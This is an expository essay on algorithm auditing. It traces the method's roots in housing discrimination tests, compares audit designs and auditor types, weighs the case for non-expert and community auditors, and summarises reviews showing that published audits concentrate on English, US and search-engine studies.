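# Expert-led algorithm auditing: its problems, its barriers to entry and the case for non-expert auditors

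## What an algorithm audit is and who carries it out

An algorithm audit is repeated, systematic testing of an algorithmic system's outputs to find out how the system works or whom it harms. Auditors have tested search engines, social media feeds, online shops and, less often, the software that employers, banks and police forces use to make decisions about people. The owners of these systems rarely show outsiders the code, so an auditor usually enters chosen inputs, records the outputs and compares them.

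Almost anyone can type a query into a search engine, but Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* that most audit methods in the research literature need someone with technical expertise to start or direct the work. Critics of the field want people without that expertise to take a larger part. Their case depends on what auditors do and who chooses the tests.

### How it works and what it does to people

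*Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) defines an algorithm audit as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output to draw conclusions about its hidden workings and possible effects. A single offensive search result could have many causes, so only a pattern across many queries supports a conclusion about the system.

Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2024), in *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing*, adopt a distinction that the data ethics researcher Brent Mittelstadt drew in 2016. One of its categories is the functionality audit, which examines how an algorithm works. For example, researchers might set up several TikTok accounts, vary each account's location or the videos it likes, and see which of these changes the feed.

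In an impact audit, the auditor studies how an algorithm's outputs affect people, checking the outputs for bias, misrepresentation and other distortions. Urman and colleagues cite a 17-country comparison by Sebastian Scherr and others, who found that how often Google displayed suicide helplines depended heavily on the user's language and location.

If a company runs the same algorithm everywhere, a finding about how it works in one country may hold in another. Findings about its impact are less likely to hold elsewhere because the pool of content differs from one language to the next.

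Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) observe in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that the word "audit" has come to cover almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including plain measurements of accuracy. Social scientists use the term "audit study" in an older, stricter sense.

### Origins in tests for discrimination

An audit study in the social sciences is a field experiment, which takes place in a real setting instead of a laboratory. Researchers use it mainly to detect discrimination where surveys and interviews would draw socially acceptable answers, as Gaddis (2017) explains in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*. For example, few landlords will tell an interviewer that they turn away Black tenants.

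A rental test from the United States in the early 1970s shows the logic of an audit. Urman and colleagues describe how couples posing as flat-hunters visited 25 apartment houses that had advertised for tenants. Some couples were white and others belonged to an ethnic minority, but all gave the same backstory and were similar in other respects. Landlords told 80% of the white couples, but fewer than half of the minority couples, that a flat was free.

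A single visit could not prove discrimination, since the flat might really have been let an hour earlier. The evidence was the gap of more than 30 percentage points between couples whom the researchers had matched as closely as they could on everything but ethnicity. The test covered only 25 buildings in one Southern California city, so it could not measure discrimination across the country.

An audit's findings also depend on what the testers record. Donnerstein, Donnerstein and Koch (1975), in *Racial discrimination in apartment rentals*, sent Black and white testers to 18 apartment managers and found substantial discrimination in whether a flat was available, but none in the rents and fees. An audit that recorded only rents and fees would have missed this discrimination.

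Later studies made the matching more exact. The economist John Yinger, who worked on housing audits for the US government, sets out four tools for it. Yinger, in *Closed Doors, Opportunities Lost*, lists:

- matching testers by sex, age and general appearance;
- assigning them similar incomes and family circumstances for the visit;
- training them together, so that they behave alike; and
- timing their visits close together, in a random order.

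Accounts differ on where the method came from, which matters for who should control it. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, credit economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development in the 1970s. Oh and Yinger (2015), in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, trace it to the Committee on Civil Rights in East Manhattan, a civil rights group, in the 1950s.

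From 1950 the committee tested how restaurants treated Black and white diners. According to HuffPost's *The Jim Crow North*, it sent 153 volunteer members to 62 Manhattan restaurants. In 1953 and 1954 its testers visited 27 housing firms and encountered discrimination at 22 of them. The committee called this a "community audit", and one of its aims was to give a varied group of people direct experience of discrimination. Social scientists supervised the housing tests, so the work was a partnership between experts and laypeople.

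That partnership weakened as the method spread. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (Wienk, Reid and colleagues, 1979) reported on the housing department's first national study, which included 3,264 audits in 40 metropolitan areas, according to Yinger. For a second national study in 1989, local fair housing organisations hired and trained the testers and carried out about 3,800 audits. But central research staff wrote the procedures, drew the sample of newspaper advertisements and randomly chose which tester would go first. Researchers at two institutions then analysed the data.

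Vecchione and colleagues give several reasons for the gradual shift towards researcher control. Partnerships with communities took a lot of resources and did little to advance academic careers, while journals and colleagues came to expect more elaborate statistics. Applications for jobs and homes also moved online. Researchers turned to correspondence studies, in which they send out fictitious applications that differ only in, for example, the applicant's name. In one such study, a few researchers answered more than 1,300 job advertisements without sending any testers in person. Correspondence studies gave researchers more scale and control, but let them observe only the employer's first response.

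### Five designs for auditing a platform

Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the audit study to internet platforms, which they expected to be harder than the housing studies of the 1970s. Those studies measured how common discrimination was among landlords in general, and no individual landlord mattered much. But an audit of web search is in effect an audit of Google, which can fight back. Each platform also works differently, so auditors are likely to need purpose-built software for each one. Sandvig and colleagues described five audit designs, which make different demands.

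In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and read it. US regulators set a precedent for disclosure in 1984, when they required operators of airline reservation systems to reveal their ranking criteria to anyone who asked, after American Airlines had used its SABRE system to push its own flights up the list. Reading modern code takes a high level of programming skill, and even that may not be enough. Expert programmers have publicly disagreed about what one disclosed part of Reddit's ranking code does. Harm can also arise from the combination of code and data, in which case the code alone does not reveal it. The main expense is likely to be expert time, but access is a bigger obstacle, because the owner must agree to hand over the code or be compelled to by law.

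A non-invasive user audit draws on people's ordinary use of a platform. Researchers survey users about what they saw, or ask them to share their searches and results. The Markup, a US news organisation, did something similar in its Citizen Browser project, in which a panel of people installed a custom browser that tracked data from their Facebook and YouTube accounts. Researchers need the users' consent, but not normally the platform's. The main skills required are sampling and statistics, and recruiting a panel diverse enough to reveal discrimination by race or income can be very expensive. Users supply the data, while the researchers set the questions and draw the conclusions. Those conclusions are weaker than an experiment's because the researchers don't deliberately vary anything, and because people's memories of what a website showed them are unreliable.

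In a scraping audit, the researcher writes a script that sends a platform many requests and stores the replies. A journalist at The Atlantic used this method in 2014 to count the 76,897 micro-genres into which Netflix sorted its films. The auditor makes all the decisions and must be able to program, but has no participants to recruit or pay, which keeps costs down. Platforms' terms of service often forbid automated collection. Sandvig and colleagues also warned that scraping might break the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a risk that later court rulings have reduced.

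A sock-puppet audit most closely resembles the rental test. The researchers create fake accounts, each imitating a kind of user, and vary one characteristic at a time. They can give an account a trait that real volunteers may be unwilling to discuss, such as poverty or HIV status. They need skills in programming and experimental design, and the money to build and run the accounts. They also deceive the platform, usually in breach of its terms. This design gives researchers the most control over the test, and no member of the public takes part.

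In a crowdsourced audit, people replace the puppets. Researchers recruit them through a service such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and tell them what to do on the platform. The testers need only be able to use a website, but the organisers must design the tasks, pay for them and analyse the results. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising of the five designs, partly for legal reasons, since rules against bots are unlikely to apply to a person who does by hand exactly what a bot would have done.

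### Many participants, few decisions

A crowdsourced audit can involve many members of the public without giving them a say in its design or conclusions. Suppose researchers pay 500 lay people in 20 countries to search for the same phrase and send in their results. The participants don't choose the phrase or the search engine, see each other's results, or decide whether the differences amount to harm.

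Shen and colleagues make the same objection to actual practice. Crowdworkers usually work alone on fragments of a task defined by someone else, often without a clear idea of where the audit is heading, and they may not resemble the platform's users. When the computer scientist Aniko Hannak and others tested leading shopping sites for price discrimination, they hired Mechanical Turk workers as testers, but it was still the researchers' audit. The housing testers of 1989 had a similar role.

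Sandvig and colleagues also imagined a looser version, a "collaborative audit" by volunteers who care about the issue. Their closest example, a website called BiddingForTravel, involved no researchers. Customers of the travel site Priceline reported there what they had bid for hotel rooms and whether they had succeeded, and other members analysed the pooled reports and gave advice. Some came to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as guidance was false. The members' method was informal, and Sandvig and colleagues thought a more systematic approach would make such conclusions more reliable. But the customers had chosen the question themselves, because the answer affected what they paid.

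### First-, second- and third-party audits

Audits also differ in the auditor's relationship to the system's owner.

In a first-party audit, the owner tests its own system. Twitter, for example, said it had checked its image-cropping tool for bias before putting it into use. An internal team can see the code and data and can fix faults before release, but it answers to the company it is auditing.

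For a second-party audit, the owner hires a contractor. The contractor may get similar access and brings an outside view, but the owner pays and can set the terms.

A third-party auditor has no contract with the algorithm's owner. Urman and colleagues call such work "adversarial" because the company did not commission it and it may expose something the company would prefer to keep quiet. Third parties can publish what they like, but they generally have the poorest access. Regulators are an exception, since the law may give them inspection powers that a university lacks. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, suggests that a regulator might examine whether a platform amplifies COVID-19 misinformation or recommends harmful content to children. It also found little agreement on what such an inspection should involve.

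An auditor's independence is separate from their expertise. A professor and a group of dissatisfied hotel customers can both be third-party auditors, and a company can invite untrained users into a first-party audit.

### Who counts as an expert

In an expert-led audit, people with research or technical training control the question, the design and the analysis, even if others supply the data. A non-expert auditor is someone without training in auditing or machine learning who helps to choose, run or interpret the tests. Whether an audit is expert-led depends on who controls the decisions, which a list of participants does not show.

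*Learning About Algorithm Auditing in Five Steps*, by Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, divides an audit into five stages: forming a hypothesis, choosing the inputs, running the test, analysing the data and reporting the results. Its main example is an audit of Google Image Search for gender and racial bias. The researchers formed the hypothesis, chose 100 occupations to search for and used software to collect the top 100 images for each. They then paid crowdworkers to label the race and gender of the people in the images, compared the labels with US employment statistics and wrote the paper. Although the result depended on lay people's judgements, the audit was expert-led because the researchers decided what to do at each stage.

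Everyday algorithm auditing is at the other end, where users detect and test harmful algorithmic behaviour during ordinary use, without a researcher organising them. User-engaged audits fall between the two, with researchers or companies involving users in roles that range from a minor task to real influence over the audit.

A "non-expert" lacks training in auditing but may still have relevant knowledge. Affected people, meaning those who bear the consequences of a system's decisions whether or not they use it, may be experts in their own situation. Shen and colleagues give the example of a product team that worked for months on gender and racial bias in an image-captioning system, but learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". A member of either congregation could see the mistake without technical training, though working out how often it happens, and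 why, takes a different skill.

Some people have both kinds of knowledge. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini's own experiences with facial recognition led to *Gender Shades*, an audit of racial disparities in systems that classify faces by gender. The researcher Latanya Sweeney began an audit of online advertising after a Google search for her own name produced an advertisement suggesting an arrest record. These two expert-led audits do not show whether a field made up mostly of trained researchers has enough people with the relevant experience.

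Critics make three main claims against expert-led auditing:

- Its coverage is narrow. Urman and colleagues argue that auditors concentrate on Western platforms and English-language content, and seldom reach the systems that employers, police forces and immigration authorities use.
- Access to the work is unequal. On their account, established researchers at prestigious institutions can obtain data and withstand a legal threat more easily than others can.
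- It misses harms. Shen and colleagues hold that some failures appear only in everyday use, or only to people whose background equips them to recognise the problem.

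## Why researchers may be poor stand-ins for the people affected

Researchers who run an expert-led audit usually act for people who have no say in it. Critics give five independent reasons to doubt that they do this well.

### Harms that appear only in use

First, researchers may not know which harms to look for. If some harms appear only in a particular setting, as Shen and colleagues hold, an auditor with no experience of that setting will probably not think to test for them.

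Shen and colleagues draw partly on "emergent bias", a term that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum introduced in the 1990s for bias that arises only after people start using a finished system. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter, is an extreme case. Users talked to it in ways its developers had not foreseen. In less than 24 hours it was producing racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft had to shut it down. Because Tay learned these messages after its release, testers could have found the problem beforehand only if they had guessed how users would behave.

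The argument also draws on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's idea of situated action, which holds that people work out what to do as circumstances arise instead of following a plan made in advance. For example, an engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the phrase concerned people from certain countries, such as Lebanon. Other users tried their own examples and found the same error for other countries. An auditor would have needed to read Persian to see the mistake, and even then might not have thought to test condolences country by country.

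Researchers may also overlook what users tell them. *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (2025) uses the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term "hermeneutical injustice", which applies when people lack the concepts they need to interpret their own experience. Online communities often develop such concepts themselves, but researchers bring their own vocabulary and may ignore the community's. If a community's name for a harm is not among the researchers' categories, the audit will not count that harm.

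However, people affected by a system do not necessarily understand it. Feminist standpoint theory holds that marginalised people can have an advantage in knowing about oppression, but it treats experience as only a starting point. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) explains that a group achieves a standpoint by reflecting critically on oppressive structures and resisting them, so belonging to the group is not enough.

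Affected people may also be unable to detect the harm. *Changing Contexts and New Directions for the Use of Testing* (Freiberg and Squires, 2015) describes a New York rental manager who chatted warmly with African American testers while insisting that no flats were available. He was more businesslike with white testers, but he showed them flats. An African American flat-hunter would have had little reason to complain, because the discrimination was visible only to someone who could compare the two visits.

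Shen and colleagues accept that some harms can be detected only by comparing outputs. In "instance-based" auditing, one output is enough to show a problem. When Google's photo app labelled a picture of Black people "gorillas", that was a failure regardless of how it labelled other pictures. In "comparison-based" auditing, the auditor has to establish a pattern. Suppose advertisements suggesting an arrest record appear in 60% of searches for typically Black names and 50% of searches for other names. An auditor would need nearly 400 searches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual level of statistical significance. A few users comparing screenshots could easily miss it, or see a gap that was not there.

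Expert control also helps establish causes. According to *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), auditors who rely on real users cannot rerun a person's history on the platform with one detail changed.

These objections limit the argument from knowledge but don't defeat it. Users might notice a problem that researchers then measure, much as Shen and colleagues suggest. A more diverse research profession would also help. Safiya Noble, a professor of information studies, began examining racism in search engines after her search for "black girls", meant to find an activity for her stepdaughter and nieces, returned pornography. But no research team will include someone from every community that uses a global platform.

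Researchers could test this argument directly by giving experts and affected users the same system and the same amount of time to audit it. The argument would be stronger if the users found harms that the experts missed and later measurement confirmed those harms. It would be weaker if the experts did as well as the users after hiring a few advisers with the right languages or backgrounds.

### Researchers' careers and users' interests

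Auditors may have reasons not to investigate a problem even when they know where to find it. Urman and colleagues raise this concern in reply to Christian Sandvig, who called for a "right to audit" in a 2021 keynote. Sandvig is the University of Michigan researcher who helped define the five audit designs.

Companies tend to regard their platforms as private property. Sandvig recalled one corporation comparing scraping to walking into a shop and digging a hole in the floor "for scientific purposes". He wanted the law to do more than tolerate audits: it should explicitly allow them, and platforms should not be able to restrict them through their terms of service. He thought this right should be uncontroversial, for three reasons:

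- an audit costs a large platform almost nothing, whereas a housing test takes up a landlord's working time;
- the possible benefits are greater, because a platform's faults can affect so many people; and
- researchers act in the public interest.

Urman and colleagues dispute the third reason. Researchers benefit directly from their own research, since their income and status depend on its visibility. A large and unique dataset improves their chances of publishing in a prestigious journal and being promoted. They also have a motive to keep the data from rivals who might publish first. The conflict of interest becomes more serious when researchers with a stake in a company's data sit on the board that decides who else may use it.

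None of this proves that researchers neglect users. A researcher who builds a career on exposing a harmful system wants it exposed, as do the people it harms. Urman and colleagues acknowledge that self-interest and the public interest can coincide, but argue that nobody should assume they do. Career incentives could distort which questions researchers choose, even if they answer every one honestly. For instance, a researcher may decide not to spend a year on a fault that annoys millions of users but yields no new method.

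Users have interests and prejudices of their own. The business owners who accused the review site Yelp of bias stood to gain if they were right. Urman and colleagues also note that the harms users identify depend largely on their experiences and demographics, which is a reason to involve many kinds of people and not to rely on whoever volunteers. Shen and colleagues suggest letting a community upvote the most severe reports. If most users of a platform share a prejudice against a minority, their votes could rank the reports that matter most to that minority too low to be noticed. Researchers who fix their sample and measures in advance can publish what they find without the community's approval.

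That independence is a good reason to keep researchers involved, but it doesn't require them to choose every question alone. To test whether researchers represent users well enough, one could compare the subjects of published audits with the harms users consider most serious, and check whether auditors release their data after publishing. A close match and open data would suggest that researchers do. Urman and colleagues argue mainly from incentives and have not made this comparison. They point to sock-puppet audits to show that interests can diverge in practice.

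### Fake accounts among real users

Audit studies have always involved deception. Landlords and recruiters do not consent to take part, testers lie to them and waste their time, and researchers often never tell them about the study. Telling them can harm them further, for example by exposing them to legal action. Social scientists generally accept these practices because they consider the risk small and often have no other way to document discrimination.

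Sandvig thought algorithm audits were even easier to justify because the platform would hardly notice them. Urman and colleagues object that this reasoning leaves out the platform's other users. Researchers working online can leave permanent traces, such as fake posts or faulty code submitted to a software project, that change what other people encounter.

How much this matters depends on the test. A test advertisement will probably be one of many that a user sees in a session, so it changes little. But a researcher who wants to know whether a platform removes abusive posts may have to publish one, and it could reach members of the group it insults, who may rarely see anything like it.

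Research teams differ in how they treat these effects. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) used fake accounts, and according to its ethics statement, the experiment itself involved no human subjects. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) acknowledges that its bots might affect the platform and society, such as by adding views or likes. Its researchers ran as few bots as they could, kept to popular videos where the extra activity would make little difference, and afterwards reversed what they could.

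Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, list four parts of a deceptive act: who deceives, who is deceived, by what means, and for what purpose. The deceived may include a platform's users as well as its computers and staff, so an ethics review that covers only what the bots do to the company would be incomplete.

Careless audits can harm other researchers too. Urman and colleagues warn against "poisoning the well". If users learn to recognise researchers' behaviour, they may change their own, which would spoil later studies on the same platform.

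Defenders can reply that the public gains more than it loses. A US appeals court took this view of housing tests in 1983, when it called the deception "a relatively small price to pay to defeat racial discrimination". The argument is persuasive for a handful of bots that watch popular videos, but weaker for abusive test posts, which may harm the people the audit is meant to protect.

It's less clear that non-experts would do better. When hundreds of people post test images to a social network, they too fill other users' feeds, and no ethics committee reviews their plans. Volunteers who share records of their ordinary use add no fake activity to the platform, but researchers can't control that use as they can control fake accounts. The ethical argument therefore supports consulting users about intrusive tests more than putting them in charge.

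To find out how serious the problem is, researchers could count how many real people saw their test material, then describe the audit to a sample of users and ask whether they would have agreed to it. If few people saw the material and most of the sample would have agreed, that would largely answer the objection.

### What community partners gave earlier tests

Community partnerships shaped early housing tests, and Vecchione and colleagues maintain that auditing lost something valuable when researchers took over.

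In the 1940s and 1950s, US civil rights groups had few laws to enforce, so they had to rely on persuasion, which required information about how common discrimination was. In a "community self-survey", residents organised the study and interviewed people themselves, with training and support from researchers. A 1951 manual for these surveys explained the benefit: "Knowledge self-obtained seems more authentic than second-hand knowledge." Some groups later discussed the results with the businesses they had tested.

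Testers who had gone through the process in person could also describe it. Vecchione and colleagues quote Frances Cherry and Marc Bendick, who wrote in an earlier history of auditing that in-person audits produced "both stories and statistics". Audits that use fictitious job applications produce only the statistics, because no real applicant goes through the process.

The change of method also altered the findings. In a paired test, two matched applicants approach the same employer, so the result is evidence about that employer. Many later studies were unpaired, with each employer receiving only one kind of applicant. An unpaired study can measure discrimination across a labour market but cannot identify which employers discriminate, which Cherry and Bendick called "villainy without villains". A community group needs to know this if it wants to confront an employer. The problem applies only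 partly to algorithm audits, which usually examine one identifiable system.

Another limitation of hiring audits does carry over to algorithm audits. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in hiring, of which only 13 followed the process as far as a job offer. The review found substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview, the stage at which most studies stopped. Researchers had an ethical reason to stop early, since a tester who attends an interview may take a genuine candidate's place. Similarly, an audit of hiring software may find that the shortlist is fair but miss what managers do with it.

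Local investigators can sometimes uncover practices that standardised studies miss. Freiberg and Squires describe investigations by the Fair Housing Justice Center, a civil rights organisation in New York. One landlord controlled hundreds of flats in a mostly white part of the Bronx and never advertised, relying on white tenants to refer their acquaintances. A national study that samples advertised flats would not have tested him. In other cases, agents first told both the Black and the white tester that someone had already applied for the only flat. When the testers returned with spouses of the same race, the agents told the white couples that several flats were available and the Black couples that there were still none.

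But these successes also support the case for expertise. Testers generally have no specialist knowledge of the housing market, but they follow instructions from a coordinator who plans the test, which makes their evidence useful in law. In one investigation, a Black couple and a white couple had dozens of contacts with the same estate agent over two months. A broker had to surrender her licence after the lawsuit that followed.

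In 2019, the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his limit on Apple's credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they had access to the same assets. Many others reported similar experiences. New York's financial regulator investigated and eventually cleared Apple of wrongdoing. The users had drawn official attention to a possible problem, but they could not show that it was discrimination because they had no systematic sample or controls.

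Precise measurement can serve the people affected. The essay *Why Quantify Discrimination?* accepts that victims already know discrimination exists, but argues that researchers owe it to them to measure its effects exactly.

Vecchione and colleagues would keep experiments, and suggest that community findings could identify areas for researchers to test systematically. They also warn that strict controls can leave out part of what researchers are trying to measure. To test for racial bias, for example, an experiment might change only the name on a CV and keep the school, address and work history constant. But race also affects where people live, study and work, so changing only the name may understate the influence of race.

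The history shows that partnerships between researchers and communities can work. It is weaker evidence that they achieve more than researchers do alone, because the law, the housing market and the statistics all changed over the same decades. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by auditing similar systems, some with a community partner and some without, and following what happened to the findings. If the partnered audits found no additional harms and led to no more reforms, the historical case for partnership would rest on the value of taking part.

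### Audits as public argument

The final reason concerns the purpose of an audit. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) borrows a distinction from the sociologist Bruno Latour. An audit can treat its subject as a "matter of fact" and try to settle a specific question, such as whether error rates differ by race, or it can treat it as a "matter of concern" and leave room for disagreement about what the question should be.

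Geiger and colleagues use a coin toss to illustrate the difference between testing a procedure and judging whether it is a fair way to decide. A statistician can test whether the coin and the person tossing it are fair, but no number of tosses will show whether the matter should be decided by a coin toss. Experts in testing have no special authority on that question, so people who live with the decision should help answer it. The researchers support this view with four attempted audits.

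Gender Shades, the face-classification audit, found that three commercial systems were least accurate for darker-skinned women. None of the companies disputed the result, and Microsoft and IBM promised improvements. Two years later, a follow-up found no significant differences by gender or skin colour in the systems first tested. Critics of police surveillance still feared that more accurate software would be more useful for watching minority neighbourhoods.

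COMPAS is software that estimates whether a defendant will face new charges if released. Journalists at ProPublica compared its scores in Broward County, Florida, with two years of criminal records. Black defendants were almost twice as likely as comparable defendants to be wrongly rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score corresponded to a similar likelihood of rearrest regardless of race.

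Both claims can be true at once. Suppose the software flags 50 of 100 defendants in one group and 25 of 100 in another. Police later rearrest 80% of those flagged in each group, and the total rearrested, flagged or not, is 60 in the first group and 30 in the second. The software has then wrongly flagged 10 of the 40 people in the first group who were not rearrested, or 25%, and 5 of the 70 in the second, or about 7%. Nobody can determine from statistics which of these measures a court should care about, or whether arrests are a fair record of crime when police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

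Pymetrics sells games that employers use to screen job applicants. The company gave a university team access to its code and data, and the team checked its models against a US guideline, the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, if 10% of men pass a test, at least 8% of women should pass. The models passed, but the audit did not examine combinations of race and gender, or whether the games were a sensible way to choose employees. Pymetrics staff were co-authors of the paper, and the company then advertised itself as independently audited. After criticism from other researchers, the conference that published the paper introduced rules on disclosing conflicts of interest.

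ShotSpotter uses microphones in city neighbourhoods to alert police to sounds like gunfire. An outsider cannot safely test it by firing a gun, and the company withheld its data. The American Civil Liberties Union declined the company's offer of a confidential look at its code, partly because code without data would not settle the issue. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, instead reviewed 21 months of police records. It found that 86% of responses to alerts ended with no report of a crime, but according to a report commissioned by ShotSpotter, the records were incomplete.

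Geiger and colleagues count only Gender Shades as a success by the ordinary standard of finding and fixing a problem. They also ask whether each attempt increased the public's ability to hold institutions to account, and conclude that three of the four did and that the other, COMPAS, did in part.

This second standard is so lenient that ShotSpotter's refusal to cooperate counts in favour of the audit of its system, because the refusal motivated activists. Public argument also depends on facts that opponents cannot easily dismiss, and Gender Shades owed much of its influence to figures that no company contested. Geiger and colleagues accept that fact-finding can be enough where everyone agrees on the goals, categories and methods, but they say there was no such agreement in any of their four cases.

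Open-ended local inquiry is slower than a standard test. Geiger and colleagues anticipate this complaint and defend the slowness, because they regard haste as part of what is wrong with how companies build and sell these systems. Their argument will appeal to residents who want to stop a surveillance contract, but it offers less to a defendant who needs a wrong score corrected before the next hearing.

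None of the four cases directly tests lay control, because computer scientists, journalists and a legal organisation did most of the work, although the ShotSpotter records study took a community-centred approach. Audits in which affected residents set the scope would provide better evidence. The case for non-expert auditors would be much stronger if residents' questions led a city to change or cancel a contract after the software had passed a standard test. The record of COMPAS counts against that case. Legal challenges failed, the software remained in widespread use, and the audit inspired far more research on fairness metrics than efforts to hold anyone accountable for the system.

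## What reviews, surveys and replications show about published audits

Researchers have checked some of the complaints about expert-led auditing by counting how many audits cover each platform and language, asking auditors how they work, and repeating a few audits to see whether the findings hold. All three methods have revealed serious flaws. A flaw supports the case for non-expert auditors only if it results from experts running the audits, and some of these flaws would affect any auditor's work.

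### What auditors choose to examine

*WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024), the larger of two systematic reviews, analysed 176 audits of online platforms. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the societies that behavioural scientists have studied far more than others. Urman also co-wrote *The right to audit*, which criticises algorithm auditing for the same imbalance.

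The team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for papers that used terms such as "algorithm audit" or cited influential work on the subject. This produced 3,590 papers published up to the end of 2024. One researcher read the titles and abstracts and kept 280 papers, of which 176 remained after a full reading. Two researchers then recorded each audit's platform, problem, method, country and language, and where its authors worked.

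Search was the most common subject, with 78 audits. Google Search appeared in 67 audits and YouTube in 31, but TikTok in only five. Instagram and LinkedIn appeared in one or two each, despite their popularity. The only platforms from outside Western liberal democracies were Baidu, Douyin and Alibaba from China, and Yandex from Russia.

Most auditors collected their data by scraping, while 32 audits (18%) used crowdsourcing. The review did not record who chose the question in any audit, so it cannot show whether the participants in those 32 had a say in the design.

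Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, had earlier reviewed 62 audits and sorted them by the main problem they examined:

- distortion, such as search results that favour one political party (29 audits);
- discrimination against a group of people (21);
- misjudgement, meaning a wrong prediction or classification (7); and
- exploitation, such as inferring sensitive personal information without consent (5).

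Bandy called for more work on advertising, on combinations of identities such as race and gender, and on Twitter, TikTok and LinkedIn. Twitter has since received some attention, with 14 audits in the newer review. Otherwise the field has grown without broadening much. Auditors published one study in 2012, 22 in 2019 and more than 30 a year in 2023 and 2024. But search accounted for 40% of the audits Bandy reviewed and 44% of those in the newer review. In every year since 2018, more than two-thirds of the audits in the newer review have been about distortion.

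The two sets are not strictly comparable because Bandy included systems that institutions use on people, such as software for courts, while Urman and colleagues included only systems the public can use directly. The newer counts therefore cannot test the complaint that auditors seldom reach the software used by police and immigration authorities. Bandy's figures give it some support, since only four of the 62 audits concerned criminal justice.

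Both reviews also rely on academic publications, where trained researchers are bound to be the majority. The Priceline customers who pooled their hotel bids would not appear in either. Bandy excluded another nine papers because they examined how people experienced an algorithm without testing it. That is a reasonable definition of an audit, but it means the reviews cannot show how much testing ordinary users do.

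An auditor might sensibly start with Google, since a fault there affects so many people, but popularity does not explain why auditors neglect Instagram. Convenience is probably part of the reason, because a script can query a search engine without an account, while much social media activity takes place inside a phone app. People who already use the app every day would not have that difficulty, although they would still need a way to record what they saw.

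### Languages and countries

The skew is greater for language than for platform. The table compares the share of audits in several languages with two possible benchmarks, the share of online content in each language and the share of the world's people who speak it. Some audits covered more than one language. A dash means the review gives no figure.

| Language | Audits | Share of audits | Share of online content | Share of world's people |
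|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 132 | 75.4% | 49% | 18% |
| German | 15 | 8.6% | 5.6% | – |
| Russian | 9 | 5.1% | 3.9% | – |
| French | 7 | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4% |
| Spanish | 5 | 2.9% | 6% | 7% |
| Chinese | 5 | 2.9% | – | 13% |
| Japanese | 1 | 0.6% | 5.1% | – |
| Hindi | 0 | 0% | – | 7% |

The percentages are out of 175 because language was irrelevant to one audit, which examined how Google Maps draws borders. Of the rest, 132 used English. That is roughly one and a half times as many as if auditors had chosen languages by their share of online content (about 86), and four times as many as if they had chosen by number of speakers (about 32).

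Online content is the more lenient benchmark. It has some justification, since an auditor can test only what a platform has available to show, but it is a poor guide to where harm is likely. A platform may serve Hindi speakers badly because it has less Hindi material to draw on, and an auditor who follows the content will pay less attention to them for the same reason.

English's exact share of the audits is uncertain. The two researchers agreed on an audit's language only 80% of the time, less often than on anything else they recorded. They also put 17 audits with several unspecified languages in a separate category. If all 17 included English, its share would rise to 85%.

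The English search terms could have missed audits published in other languages, so the team also searched in German, French, Spanish, Italian, Russian and Mandarin, and found no audits that tested a system. They did not search in Hindi, Arabic or Japanese, and a database of academic papers would miss most reports by newspapers and campaign groups.

The pattern is similar for countries. The United States featured in 100 audits, followed by Germany with 24 and the United Kingdom with 10. Another 44 audits covered a mix of countries that the reviewers could not separate.

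Technical access cannot explain why so many audits use English and none focuses on Hindi. Lack of access could plausibly limit audits of police software, which an outsider may never see, but Urman and colleagues chose platforms that people use all over the world to rule out this explanation. A researcher in Boston or Delhi can type a Hindi query into Google without needing Google's code or permission.

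Access to public platforms is not perfectly equal. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* set out to compare feeds in several countries, but the choice of countries depended partly on where the researchers could rent a proxy server, which makes an account appear to be in another place. In Italy, TikTok banned their accounts so quickly that they had to give up there. Researchers also differ in money, legal protection and access to data, even when they study public platforms.

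Another explanation is that researchers study the places where they work. At least one author of 96 papers worked at a US institution, and German institutions contributed to 32. India and China contributed to three each. This fits the attention to the United States and Germany, but it fails elsewhere:

- Researchers in Switzerland contributed to 15 papers, none of which focused on Switzerland.
- Researchers in the Netherlands contributed to 14, but Dutch users or content rarely appeared except in comparisons of several countries.
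- Seven audits covered Russia, and none had an author at a Russian institution.

The review does not establish why Swiss researchers focus on other countries. They may expect findings about the United States to interest more journals, or they may find English queries easier to share with colleagues.

The neglect of widely spoken languages is the flaw in the published record that is easiest to attribute to the people who run audits, because hundreds of millions of others could type the missing queries. Filling this gap doesn't require non-experts. A professor in Delhi could do it, and Urman and colleagues recommend more collaboration between regions and a wider range of conference organisers and journal editors. But volunteers would be a quicker way to reach languages in which few auditors work.

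### Gender and race in two categories

The review also examined how auditors divide people into groups. Of the 176 audits, 46 compared groups of people. Gender featured in 38 of these, and 32 of the 38 used only two categories, women and men. Race featured in 17, five of which used only two categories, either white and non-white or white and Black. Eleven of the 17 examined only the United States.

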